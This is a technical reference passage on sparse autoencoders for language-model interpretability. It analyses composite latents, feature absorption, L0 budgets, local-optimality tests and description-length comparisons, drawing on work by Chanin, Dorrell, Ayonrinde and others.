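### When the number of active latents is fixed

A TopK autoencoder uses up to k latents per token and has no sparsity penalty for a composite latent to reduce. A composite latent instead frees one of the k slots by representing two features at once. The benefit is however much the next latent improves reconstruction, which is zero if the token has no other features to represent.

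This makes the threshold depend on how crowded the tokens are. With perpendicular features of strength 1, the composite removes a squared error of 1 from every joint token that has more than k features. A latent for C removes the same amount from every token where C is present and there are at most k features. On more crowded tokens, C can only take a slot from an equally strong feature, so its latent gains nothing. The pair therefore wins when

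q × (share of joint tokens over budget) > p_C × (share of C's tokens within budget)

If k is 1 and no other features are present, both shares are 100%, so the pair wins as soon as it is more common than C. For a more realistic case, suppose the number of other features on a token averages 10 and follows a Poisson distribution, as the count of many rare and independent events does:

| k | Joint tokens over budget | C's tokens within budget | Pair must be this many times as common as C |
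|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 67% | 46% | 0.69 |
| 15 | 14% | 92% | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 99.7% | 140 |

Almost any composite is more useful than a new feature when the budget is half the typical number of features, but composites are nearly useless when the budget is twice that number.

In a BatchTopK autoencoder, a slot freed on one token can go to another token where it removes more error. Every slot therefore has the same value v, the squared error that one more slot could remove somewhere in the batch. The composite gains v on each joint token. The latent for C gains 1 − v on each of its tokens, because it uses a slot there. At v = 0.1, the pair must be 9 times as common as C for the composite to gain as much. The same calculation applies to JumpReLU autoencoders whose L0 penalty has λ = v. As the budget grows, v falls, and it reaches zero once every feature on every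 token has a slot. This agrees with a theorem by Peng and colleagues that undersized dictionaries keep the most prevalent features if the sparsity is suitably chosen.

### A budget slightly too small

*Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, shows how sensitive the learned directions are to the budget. The smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an average L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly.

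The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change had to come from the training objective. The latents for the four other features each gained a positive component of the shared feature, but no component of the other three. When the correlations were negative, the added component was negative. The mixing increased as the correlations grew stronger and as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

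A larger version had 50 features with random correlations, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, while at 18 some were mixed but many were still correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared the autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 with one they built from the true features and limited to the same L0. The mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained autoencoder and 4.88 for the correct one.

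Researchers usually compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. *The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, a companion post on the same 50 features, points out that they would reject a perfect dictionary by this test at any L0 below the true L0. Good reconstruction from few latents is therefore poor evidence that the latents match features.

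A theorem in the paper explains part of the pressure. It covers an autoencoder with tied weights, no offsets and one correct latent per feature. If, on some tokens, one feature's latent is active while another feature is present but the limit keeps its latent inactive, then tilting the active latent slightly towards the missing feature always lowers the average error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum if any token has more features than the number of latents allowed to be active.

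The trained autoencoders showed no mixing when the correlation between two features was zero and negative mixing when it was negative. The theorem implies positive mixing in both cases, because it requires only that the features sometimes occur together. This difference probably arises because the theorem leaves out the offset b. The offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every token, so tilting a latent helps only if the feature is missing more or less often than average when that latent is active.

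These experiments gave the autoencoder as many latents as features, or fewer, so they provide little evidence about composites that use spare latents. A worked example in the same paper is closer to that case. It has two features, A and B, and allows one active latent per token. A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with B on another 40%. With one latent for each feature, the average error is 0.4. Changing the latent for A to a 60:40 mix of A and B reduces the error to 0.154.

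The example keeps the other latent fixed on B. If that latent can also move, the best solution is to leave A's latent on A and point the other along A + B, which reduces the error to zero. This solution is a true composite, and tied weights don't prevent it here, although they do under L1. On a joint token, the composite latent has the largest activation, so the one-slot limit turns off A's latent without the encoder having to suppress it.

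### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows how many features are present on a typical token of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of the right L0 in the dictionary itself, using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. If two latents for perpendicular features both include some third feature, with weights γ₁ and γ₂, their cosine rises from 0 to γ₁γ₂. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average. In the model with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 latents for those features, it was lowest near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once, so the right L0 depends on the dictionary's width.

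They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and on Llama-3.2-1b, a small model from Meta, at many values of L0. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. As a separate check, they used more than 100 tasks in which a simple classifier detects a property of the text from a few latents. Performance on these tasks peaked at an L0 near 200. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed have an L0 below 100. If 200 is roughly right, these autoencoders are well within the range where the budget distorts directions.

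The evidence for a single correct L0 is weaker. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the average cosine stayed close to its minimum over a wide range of L0 values, and the paper recommends the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low. At an L0 of 750, the budget seemed to be too small for some latents and too large for others. JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because it has a separate activation threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents after training.

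Finding the minimum also requires training many autoencoders. An automatic search during training worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The search has to start above the correct L0 and move down, because an autoencoder that started at an L0 of 2 and moved up to the correct 11 never fully recovered, while one that started at 20 did. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* (2025) tried a different remedy on 20 artificial features with a true L0 of 5. It added the reconstruction errors at L0s of 4 and 8, and the autoencoder recovered all the features when the error at 8 had 20 times as much weight as the error at 4.

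The average cosine between latents detects composites poorly, because a dictionary could have the lowest possible average and still contain many composites such as "blue square". A dictionary of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs of directions. Suppose 10,000 of the latents were composites, each with a cosine of 0.71 to the latents for its two ingredients and a cosine of zero to every other latent. By a calculation made for this reference, they would raise the average by less than 0.00003, while random directions in 2,000 dimensions average about 0.018. The average does detect a common feature that leaks into thousands of latents, because the leak changes the cosines of millions of pairs.

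### Would more latents or a smaller penalty help?

Widening the dictionary solves the problem in Till's original example if A and B keep a fixed proportion, because the fourth latent then goes to C. In larger cases, C gets a latent only once the dictionary has room for everything more valuable, which can take many latents. One hundred independent features that are each present on 10% of tokens form 4,950 pairs, each present on 1% of tokens. At λ = 0.1, a latent for any one of these pairs, considered alone, reduces the loss more than a latent for a feature present on fewer than 1 in 1,600 tokens. The pairs would not all come before the rare feature, because their savings overlap. For example, on a token with three of the common features, latents for all three pairs together save 0.88 of L1, which is less than three times the 0.59 that one pair latent saves alone. Still, the number of pairs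 grows with the square of the number of common features.

Till also argued that extra latents might go to further mixtures of A and B, in different proportions, before any went to C. This is possible, but the effect is limited for any one pair. In the earlier test case, strengths are uniform. If C varies in the same way and A and B share a single slot on each joint token, a second composite lowers the average squared error on joint tokens from 0.083 to 0.033. A latent for C removes an average of 0.33 from each token with C, so the second composite reduces total error more only if the pair is more than 6.6 times as common as C. All further mixtures of A and B together can remove at most the remaining 0.033. The argument is weaker still under a small L1 penalty, because an ordinary encoder has a lower loss with separate latents when strengths vary.

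Widening the dictionary doesn't eliminate composites. The autoencoder in *Broken Latents* still learned one with twice as many latents as features. In a discussion below *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, one of the researchers said that wider dictionaries make absorption (a general latent failing to activate where a more specific one already carries its direction) much worse, but expected them to have less hedging. Widening thus helps with missing features and tilted directions, but makes more latents available for composites. Some broad features may return in very wide dictionaries, as Peng and colleagues found, but with unlimited width, every possible activation could have its own latent.

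A smaller λ limits displacement more directly. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the required ratio from 16 to 170, so a pair that occurs on 1% of tokens can only displace features that occur on fewer than 1 in 17,000 tokens. But if the strengths are fixed and an unused latent is available, adding a composite still lowers the loss at any λ above zero.

Till objected that a smaller λ also weakens the incentive to use one latent per feature. At λ = 0, all dictionaries that reconstruct equally well have the same loss, including ones whose latents respond to unrelated features. Till doubted that any value in between would avoid both problems, because Bricken and colleagues had seen feature splitting at every λ they tried. This is weak evidence, since splitting can have causes other than composites. In the idealised case with three perpendicular features and three latents, any sufficiently small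 positive λ gives the correct dictionary the lowest loss. With real activations, which contain noise and overlapping directions, the usable range could be much narrower.

In autoencoders with a fixed budget of k active latents, raising k corresponds to lowering λ. Raising k up to the true L0 reduces both mixing and the benefit of composites. If k exceeds the true L0, several dictionaries may reconstruct the data equally well, and training can settle on a wrong one.

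Another approach is to reserve latents for rare features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) divides the latents into groups with different target firing rates, each half the one before. Training minimises reconstruction error alone, and a separate rule adjusts each latent's offset to keep its firing rate near the target. A latent for "marmoset" then doesn't have to compete with one for "cat". This should protect C from a pair that is 16 times as common, but not from pairs about as rare as C, which would compete for latents in the same group.

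## Nested features, stability and unlimited width

Some features occur only where a broader one is present. For example, every labrador is a dog, so a model that represents both would have "labrador" present only on tokens where "dog" is present. For such a nested pair, a composite latent lowers both L0 and L1 without using an extra latent, so limiting the width doesn't prevent it. Under L1, separate latents for the two features are not a local optimum. Separate latents for independent features can be a local optimum, but only among dictionaries of the same width. With unlimited width, the L1 optimum has a latent for every direction in which activations occur.

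### A composite that needs no extra latent

Let A be "dog" and B "labrador", with directions u and v and strength 1 when present. B never occurs without A, so the co-occurrence rate q equals p_B. The factored code has an L0 of p_A + p_B. Another code also has two latents, one for "dog but not labrador" and a "labrador" latent whose decoder direction points along u + v. Because the "labrador" latent also supplies the dog direction, every token with a dog activates exactly one latent and L0 falls to p_A.

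Reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty on each joint token falls by as much as in the three-latent code, which is 1 under L0 and, for perpendicular directions, 0.59 under L1. The third latent, for B alone, would never be active here. Since no other feature loses its latent, the composite lowers the total penalty even if the pair is rare.

The "dog" latent is off on every labrador, which is called absorption. If the penalty measured bits, adding "dog" would take almost no extra bits once "labrador" was known, but L0 and L1 count the "dog" latent in full.

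Encoding is also easier than for independent features. The "labrador" latent's activation depends only on the strength of B, and the "dog" latent's activation is a − b, so neither requires an offset. The earlier proof that, when strengths vary, an ordinary encoder cannot use composites exactly relied on tokens with B alone, and a nested pair has none. If the "labrador" latent points along v + δu, where δ is the share of the dog direction it includes, the "dog" latent's activation must be a − δb. This works as long as a is never less than δb. If both strengths range from 1 to 2, δ = ½ is exact and lowers L1 by 0.38b on every joint token. L0 hardly changes, because the "dog" latent usually stays weakly active. Varying strengths therefore only partly prevent an L1 penalty from favoring composites of nested features.

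*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the effect, proves that L1 falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof does not rescale the absorbing latent's decoder direction to length one, so L1 falls by δ per joint token. With rescaling, L1 falls by 1 + δ − √(1 + δ²), which also grows steadily with δ but reaches 0.59 instead of 1 at δ = 1. In both cases, even partial absorption lowers L1, whereas L0 falls only when the parent's latent switches off.

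### Absorption in trained autoencoders

The toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* changed only the dependence between two features. An L1-trained autoencoder with four latents was trained on four perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered every one. The researchers then let the second feature occur only with the first, still on 5% of inputs. The second feature's latent now had a decoder direction along the sum of the two features, and the first feature's latent switched off whenever the second feature was present. The autoencoder still represented the two independent features correctly.

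Absorption lowered the pair's L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and its L1 from 0.30 to 0.27. If the features were independent, the same two latents could not achieve these reductions without error, because the second feature would usually occur without the first.

Absorption can occur even when nesting is imperfect. In another run, B occurred with A 95% of the time and alone otherwise. On joint tokens, A's latent activated at 0.67 and B's at 1.05. When B occurred alone, its latent activated at 0.95. A calculation made for this reference shows that all three activations fit a decoder direction for B's latent along v + u/3, so that latent had absorbed a third of A.

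That is more than the value that minimises the loss. Tilting B's latent towards A reduces the L1 penalty on joint tokens but causes an error when B is alone, and for small λ the two effects balance at δ ≈ 9.5λ. A's latent had an activation of 1.00 when A was alone, so L1 can have shrunk it by no more than about 0.005. This means λ is at most 0.01 and the best δ is below 0.1. Training may have stopped before the excess disappeared.

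Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK autoencoder with a budget of two active latents per input on average, trained on data with 12 features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while the other ten features were each present on 15% of all inputs. Inputs had 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the budget. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether absorption would occur with a larger budget.

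Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. One latent responded to words starting with S but not to "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large as the main latent's, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore used the absorbed component to identify the letter.

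The low cosine can also make absorption hard to notice in the decoder. In the toy model, the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent. A child feature much stronger than its parent lowers this cosine and increases the L1 reduction from absorption. If a perpendicular child is five times as strong, absorption reduces L1 by 1 + 5 − √26, or 90% of the parent's activation, compared with 59% at equal strengths.

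Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including ones trained with L1 and TopK. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates.

Some papers use "absorption" in a second sense. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026), it means that a parent latent replaces the latents of several children present at once. This discards the differences between the children, so it lowers the training objective only if the L0 penalty exceeds α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of children present and α is the length of the part of each child that the parent lacks. The "dog" and "labrador" kind of absorption has no such threshold because it discards nothing.

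### Testing whether a code is locally optimal

Dorrell derives absorption from a more general condition on L1-trained dictionaries. The objective is the usual L1 loss, but no encoder restricts the activations, which need only be nonnegative. (Dorrell writes the penalty weight as 2λ, so Dorrell's λ is λ/2 here.) At a local optimum, no small change to the activations and directions lowers the loss.

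In one such change, a small step towards absorption, latent i responds slightly less whenever latent j is active, and j's decoder direction tilts to make up the difference. This is possible if j is never active while i is off. Otherwise, i's activation would have to go below zero whenever j is active without i, which is not allowed.

To state the condition, divide each latent's activation by its mean over all tokens and subtract 1:

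gⱼ = fⱼ / mean(fⱼ) − 1

This equals −1 when the latent is off and averages zero. Let cᵢⱼ be the cosine between the decoder directions of latents i and j. At a local optimum, every latent i must satisfy

(−cᵢ₁, −cᵢ₂, …, −cᵢₙ) ∈ convex hull of {(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) on tokens where fᵢ = 0}

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. With two latents, the condition is just that −c lies between the lowest and highest values of one latent's g while the other is off. The following table applies it to perpendicular features at the rates from the toy experiment, 25% for A and 5% for B:

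| Code | g of B's latent while A's latent is off | Required value, −c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, independent features | −1 to 19 | 0 | passes |
| Separate latents, nested features | −1 only | 0 | fails |
| Absorption, nested features | −1 to 19 | −0.71 | passes |

All three codes pass when the roles of the latents are reversed. When the features are independent, B is sometimes present without A, and g then reaches 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. When B is nested, its latent is always off when A's latent is off, and the range shrinks to a single point. Separate latents could pass only if their cosine were 1, which would make their directions identical.

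Absorption passes because its two latents are never active together. Dorrell shows that perpendicular latents for mutually exclusive categories always pass, as long as some tokens activate none of them. Feature splitting also produces mutually exclusive categories, such as when each dog breed gets its own latent instead of all dogs sharing one. On this account, absorption is feature splitting with a leftover category, "any other dog".

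A set of latents can fail the joint condition even when every pair in it passes the pairwise one. This happens with the coloured shapes from the start of this reference if an object is present on a minority of tokens, all nine combinations are equally common and strengths are fixed. Every pair of the six separate latents passes. For example, "red" is sometimes off while "square" is on. But the six-latent code fails the joint condition because some colour is present whenever some shape is.

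A calculation made for this reference gives a code with lower L1 that still uses six latents. Half of the average colour direction is subtracted from each colour latent and added to each shape latent, and half of the average shape direction is moved from the shape latents to the colour latents. Each object has one colour and one shape, so the changes cancel and reconstruction stays exact. L1 on each object falls from 2 to 1.83, compared with 1.41 for nine composites. The "red" latent still has a cosine of 0.91 with the red feature, but it now points slightly towards the shapes and away from the other colours. L1 can therefore distort a factored code even when there are too few latents to represent all the composites.

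### One latent per ray

The test compares a dictionary only with slightly altered versions of itself, so a code can pass without having the lowest loss available. A latent that is off everywhere contributes nothing to first order. For example, a code with separate latents for two independent features passes, although adding a third latent for the pair would lower the loss. This may help explain why the eight-latent autoencoder in *Broken Latents* left two spare latents dead instead of learning a second composite.

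Dorrell's condition states that adding a latent cannot improve a locally optimal code if the reconstruction error on every token has a length of at most λ/2. Such a code is also globally optimal. The factored code for two perpendicular features violates this condition on tokens where both are active. L1 shrinks both activations by λ/2, which leaves an error of λ/2 along each direction and a total length of 0.71λ. The condition is also violated on any token with two active latents that point in different directions, because an error of length λ/2 cannot have a component of λ/2 along both.

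With unlimited latents, then, the optimum uses at most one latent per token, as the triangle inequality also implies. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) formulated dictionary learning as a convex problem in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, and Dorrell uses the same approach to show that every local optimum is global when the dictionary is wide enough. The number of latents that guarantees this is impractically large, at about half the square of the number of tokens, or 2.1 billion for a sample of 65,024 tokens.

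The optimum itself can be much narrower, because tokens can share a latent if their activations lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at the offset b. The latent on a ray has activation

f = ‖x − b‖ − λ/2

or zero if that is negative. Activations within λ/2 of b therefore need no latent at all. For small λ, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations.

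The number of rays is easy to count for the codes discussed so far. Assume fixed strengths and features that are all absent on more than half of the tokens, which keeps b at the activation with no features present:

- A nested pair has two rays, along u and u + v. Absorption already reaches the unlimited-width optimum with the same two latents that the factored code uses.
- An independent pair has three rays, so the three-latent code is optimal and further latents for this pair would be useless.
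- The coloured shapes have nine rays, one for each combination.
- If all k features can occur in any combination, there are 2ᵏ − 1 rays.

When the strengths of two features vary independently, their ratio can take any value, so the number of rays grows with the number of tokens. Dorrell concludes that splitting continues as dictionaries widen until each ray has its own latent. Peng and colleagues instead predict that features found by narrow dictionaries persist in wider ones.

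Even a single feature can have two rays. Suppose a property varies along one direction. If it is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, b equals that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise b lies in the middle of the range, and the optimum represents the property with two latents pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell connects this with reports of opposed pairs of latents in Gemma 2 that are each active on 10% to 50% of tokens.

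### Tests on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the convex-hull condition on public L1-trained autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. The main one is for layer 8, has 24,576 latents and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On 65,024 tokens of that text, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the about 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition, and none of the 77 million pairs did when Dorrell lowered the cutoff to 0.2%.

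The same autoencoder did produce violations away from its training data. Applied to activations from other layers, it had

| Layer | Violating pairs | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 146 | 77% |
| 6 | 22 | 47% |
| 7 | 0 | 30% |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 | 14% |
| 9 | 0 | 25% |
| 10 | 3 | 138% |

Pairs also failed on German and French Wikipedia and on computer code, but not on English Wikipedia. All violations across layers were strict hierarchies, in which one latent was active only when another was.

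This agrees with the theory, but the test is lenient. A pair passes if the child is active, however weakly, on even one token where the parent is off. If the child is active on 0.5% of tokens and its direction is perpendicular to the parent's, about 0.5% of its usual activation is enough. Zero violations rule out strict nesting in the sample, but a child could still occur with its parent 99% of the time.

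The violations elsewhere don't show that the test would catch a pair like "dog" and "labrador" either. In the cases Dorrell describes, they arose mostly because one latent had become active almost everywhere. One latent was the parent in 18 of the 22 violations at layer 6. In the first 40 positions of a text, it was active on 6% to 38% of tokens on layer 8 but on all of them on layer 6, so any latent specific to early positions became its child. A latent for foreign words in English prose was the parent on French text. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of one that had responded to islands and beaches.

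The coloured shapes show that testing pairs is not enough, but testing every set of latents is infeasible. Dorrell took the 25 latents closest to failing and tested each against up to 100 others. No set failed on OpenWebText, but two of the 25 latents failed on general code and three failed on Python.

Another measurement supports the L1 arithmetic more directly. At an optimum, L1 shrinkage should leave an error of λ/2 along an active latent's direction. Dorrell calculated a typical value of 2.32 from the training settings and measured 2.38 in a real dictionary.

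With the same settings, this dictionary of 24,576 latents is still far from the unlimited-width optimum. By a calculation made for this reference, λ/2 is about 3% of a token's distance from the mean activation, so hardly any token is close enough to b to need no latent. The dictionary leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, which makes its typical error about 37% of that distance. That is 12 times λ/2, the limit above which a new latent lowers the loss.

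Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be a local optimum, and they don't account for the limits of an ordinary encoder. One large synthetic experiment suggests that training may not get close to such an optimum.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained L1 autoencoders on 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to 128 nested pairs. For two nested features alone, the theoretical optimum is absorption, with one latent on the parent and one on the joint direction. Across 200 long training runs and 3,300 faster ones, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none had a latent that matched a combination of two. In the long runs, the closest latent to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and the share of latents active was 10 to 28 times the share of features present.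 Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

The missing composites are weak evidence against the absorption argument, because the autoencoders did just as badly on data without nested pairs. That data had about eight features present at once, which is crowded for 64 dimensions. In the nested data, each child occurred on only one token in 1,024, so the possible saving was small. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features or the course of training is responsible.

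## Counting bits per token

An L0 penalty adds the same amount for every active latent, however predictable that latent is. A penalty measured in bits adds less for anything the receiver could have guessed. For two features that each occur on 10% of tokens, the bit penalty is lower for separate latents than for composites unless the features occur together at least about 2.5 times as often as they would by chance. This result assumes that the message encodes each latent separately. With the same encoding, composites use fewer bits for coloured shapes even when colour and shape are independent.

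### A message about activations

Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest message from which a receiver could rebuild the data to an agreed accuracy. An explanation that captures a regularity shortens the message because the sender does not have to spell out the regularity each time it occurs.

Before sparse autoencoders existed, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, looked for representations of sensory events whose variables occur independently, so that the probability of any combination could be calculated from the separate probabilities. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed defining features as the simplest factorisation of a model's activations. To test this, the researchers randomly projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, learned dictionaries of various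 sizes from the results, and used histograms to estimate the total information in each dictionary and its latent activations. Dictionaries with the true number of factors gave the best trade-off between information and error. The researchers asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies description length to sparse autoencoders. In its setup, a sender runs the encoder and transmits the latent activations to a receiver, who runs the decoder to reconstruct the original vectors with an error of at most ε. The receiver also needs a copy of the decoder, so this is a two-part code. But the sender transmits the decoder only once, and the paper ignores its bits, assuming the dataset is very large.

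A powerful nonlinear decoder could compress the activations into a shorter message, but a person might then need to know every other latent's activation to interpret any one latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active latents should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Similarly, a person can understand "big", "blue" and "ball" one at a time and then combine them. A decoder that adds up directions meets this requirement.

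They conclude that the description length must also be a sum, with one term per latent. Each term is the latent's entropy, the average number of bits per token that the best possible code needs to transmit its activation. For a latent that is active on a fraction p of tokens, always at the same strength, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit per token for a latent active on half of all tokens, 0.469 bits at 10% and 0.081 bits at 1%.

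An explanation can be additive even if its description length is not a sum over latents. The decoder adds the same directions however the activations are encoded, so the sender could use dependence between latents to shorten the message without changing what any latent means. Coding each latent separately is therefore a further assumption, and the comparison between factored and composite codes depends on it.

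### Two features in bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to two features A and B with fixed strengths. The factored code costs

H(p_A) + H(p_B)

and the three-latent code costs

H(p_A − q) + H(p_B − q) + H(q)

Both codes reconstruct every activation exactly, and the three-latent code always has the lower L0. The following values were calculated for this reference, with each feature present on 10% of tokens. The joint entropy in the last column is the smallest average number of bits any code could use for the pair.

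| Co-occurrence rate q | Correlation | Factored code | Three-latent code | Joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (chance) | 0 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.025 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.923 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.848 |
| 0.10 (always together) | 1 | 0.938 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

If the features are independent, the factored code is shorter by 0.016 bits per token. If half of A's tokens also contain B, the composite code is shorter by 0.079 bits. The two codes are the same length just below q = 0.025, at a correlation of about 0.16. The third latent can thus shorten the message even though it must also be transmitted. Barlow and colleagues had this kind of effect in mind when they proved that enlarging a code's output channel can lower its entropy.

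The factored code is longer than the joint entropy by the mutual information between A and B, which is the number of bits that knowing one feature saves in describing the other. A per-latent code describes each feature separately, so it encodes this shared information twice. If the features are independent, the mutual information is zero and the factored code's length equals the joint entropy.

The three-latent code also wastes bits, because its latents are mutually exclusive. When the composite latent is active, the other two must be off, but the per-latent code still uses bits to encode that they are off. This waste is between 0.012 and 0.016 bits in the first three rows of the table. A composite shortens the message when the mutual information between A and B is larger than this waste.

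If the sender could use any code, the two dictionaries would need the same number of bits for their latent activations. Every pattern of active latents in one corresponds to exactly one pattern in the other, so the best code for either needs a number of bits equal to their shared joint entropy. One dictionary needs fewer bits than the other only because the code treats latents separately.

The blog version of *Interpretability as Compression* gives a rule of thumb that the factored code is typically shorter when the correlation is below p_A. The exact threshold is somewhat higher:

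| Each feature present on | Switch at q | Multiple of chance | Correlation at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.00027 | 2.7 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.53 |

For rare features, the multiple approaches e, or about 2.72. The same limit holds if A and B have different frequencies, as long as tokens with both are a small share of the tokens with either one. For features present on 1% of tokens, a correlation of only 0.02 is enough to justify a composite. Related topics and words in ordinary text could easily be more correlated than that.

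Description length and L0 give different answers for the latent for "the" in mathematical prose, one of the latents that started the debate. By this calculation, the composite would save bits only if "the" were almost three times as common in mathematical prose as in text generally. It presumably isn't, so description length would favour separate latents for "the" and for mathematical prose, whereas L0 favours adding the composite if a latent is available.

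These thresholds all assume fixed strengths. If the strengths of A and B vary in proportion, perhaps because both scale with the overall size of the activation, a composite also avoids sending the same strength twice. When A and B occur independently, each on 10% of tokens, the factored code's advantage at fixed strength is 0.016 bits per token, or 1.6 bits for each token where both occur. The composite still gives a shorter code if the shared strength takes more than 1.6 bits to transmit.

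Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, also use the picture of a sender and receiver, but they measure the length of a message by the average number of active latents instead of in bits. For perpendicular features of strength 1, they show that if every latent matches a single feature, the squared error and the number of active latents add up to the average number of features present. A dictionary with mixed latents can have a lower total, and they find that this advantage depends on how often features occur together. Their measure counts an active latent as 1 whether it is common or rare, so the result concerns L0, and a dictionary that is more efficient by this measure can still need more bits.

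### Colours that exclude one another

In the two-feature model, independence is enough to make the factored code shorter. The coloured shapes are a counterexample to any general rule of that kind. Suppose every input contains an object and all nine combinations are equally common, which makes colour and shape independent. By a calculation made for this reference,

- six factored latents cost 6 × H(1/3) = 5.51 bits
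- nine composite latents cost 9 × H(1/9) = 4.53 bits
- the joint entropy is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits

The composite code is almost a bit shorter than the factored code, although colour and shape share no information. The difference comes from redundancy within each attribute. A red object cannot be green or blue, but the per-latent code still transmits all three colour latents. It uses 2.75 bits for colour, when a single choice among three options would take 1.58. The nine composites also exclude one another, but coding them separately wastes 1.36 bits in total, compared with 2.34 for the factored latents.

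This ranking depends on the choice of offset b. Since every input has a colour and a shape, b can equal the activation for a red circle, and the latents can describe differences from it. The factored dictionary then needs four latents, with directions such as green minus red, and its code takes 3.67 bits. This is shorter than the code for a composite dictionary with the same offset, which needs eight latents and takes 4.03 bits.

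The offset no longer helps if most tokens contain no object. With an object on 10% of tokens, the six factored latents take 1.27 bits per token and the nine composites take 0.79, which is within 1% of the joint entropy. Colour and shape are no longer independent across all tokens, because each is present only when an object is. Much of the composites' advantage therefore comes from information that colour and shape share.

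A better code can remove the disadvantage without changing the dictionary. If every input contains an object, the sender can transmit one three-way choice for colour and another for shape. This takes 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 bits, which equals the joint entropy, and the receiver still gets the six factored latents.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, also group latents, though for a different purpose. They train autoencoders whose decoder directions come in blocks that switch on and off together, so one label identifies a whole block. With G blocks of b directions each, identifying k active blocks takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from G. Identifying the same number of directions individually takes log₂ C(Gb, kb) bits. For 8 active blocks out of 8,192, with four directions each, identifying the blocks takes 89 bits, while identifying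 the directions individually takes 362.

Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, an image model. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest. Like a composite, a block needs fewer labels for features that occur together, while keeping their directions separate. But the sender must transmit a number for every direction in an active block.

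### Birds and other animals

Ayonrinde and colleagues use animals and birds to show what a code can gain by using dependence between latents. With absorption, this nested pair has one latent for birds and one for all other animals. Alternatively, the sender can transmit the "animal" latent first and the "bird" latent only if "animal" is active. That conditional code costs

H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B / p_A)

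where A is "animal" and B is "bird". The following values, calculated for this reference, assume that 25% of tokens have an animal and 5% have a bird. The first row adds a case that the paper does not compare.

| Latents and code | Bits per token | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", each sent separately | 1.098 | 0.30 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", each sent separately | 1.008 | 0.25 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.992 | 0.30 |

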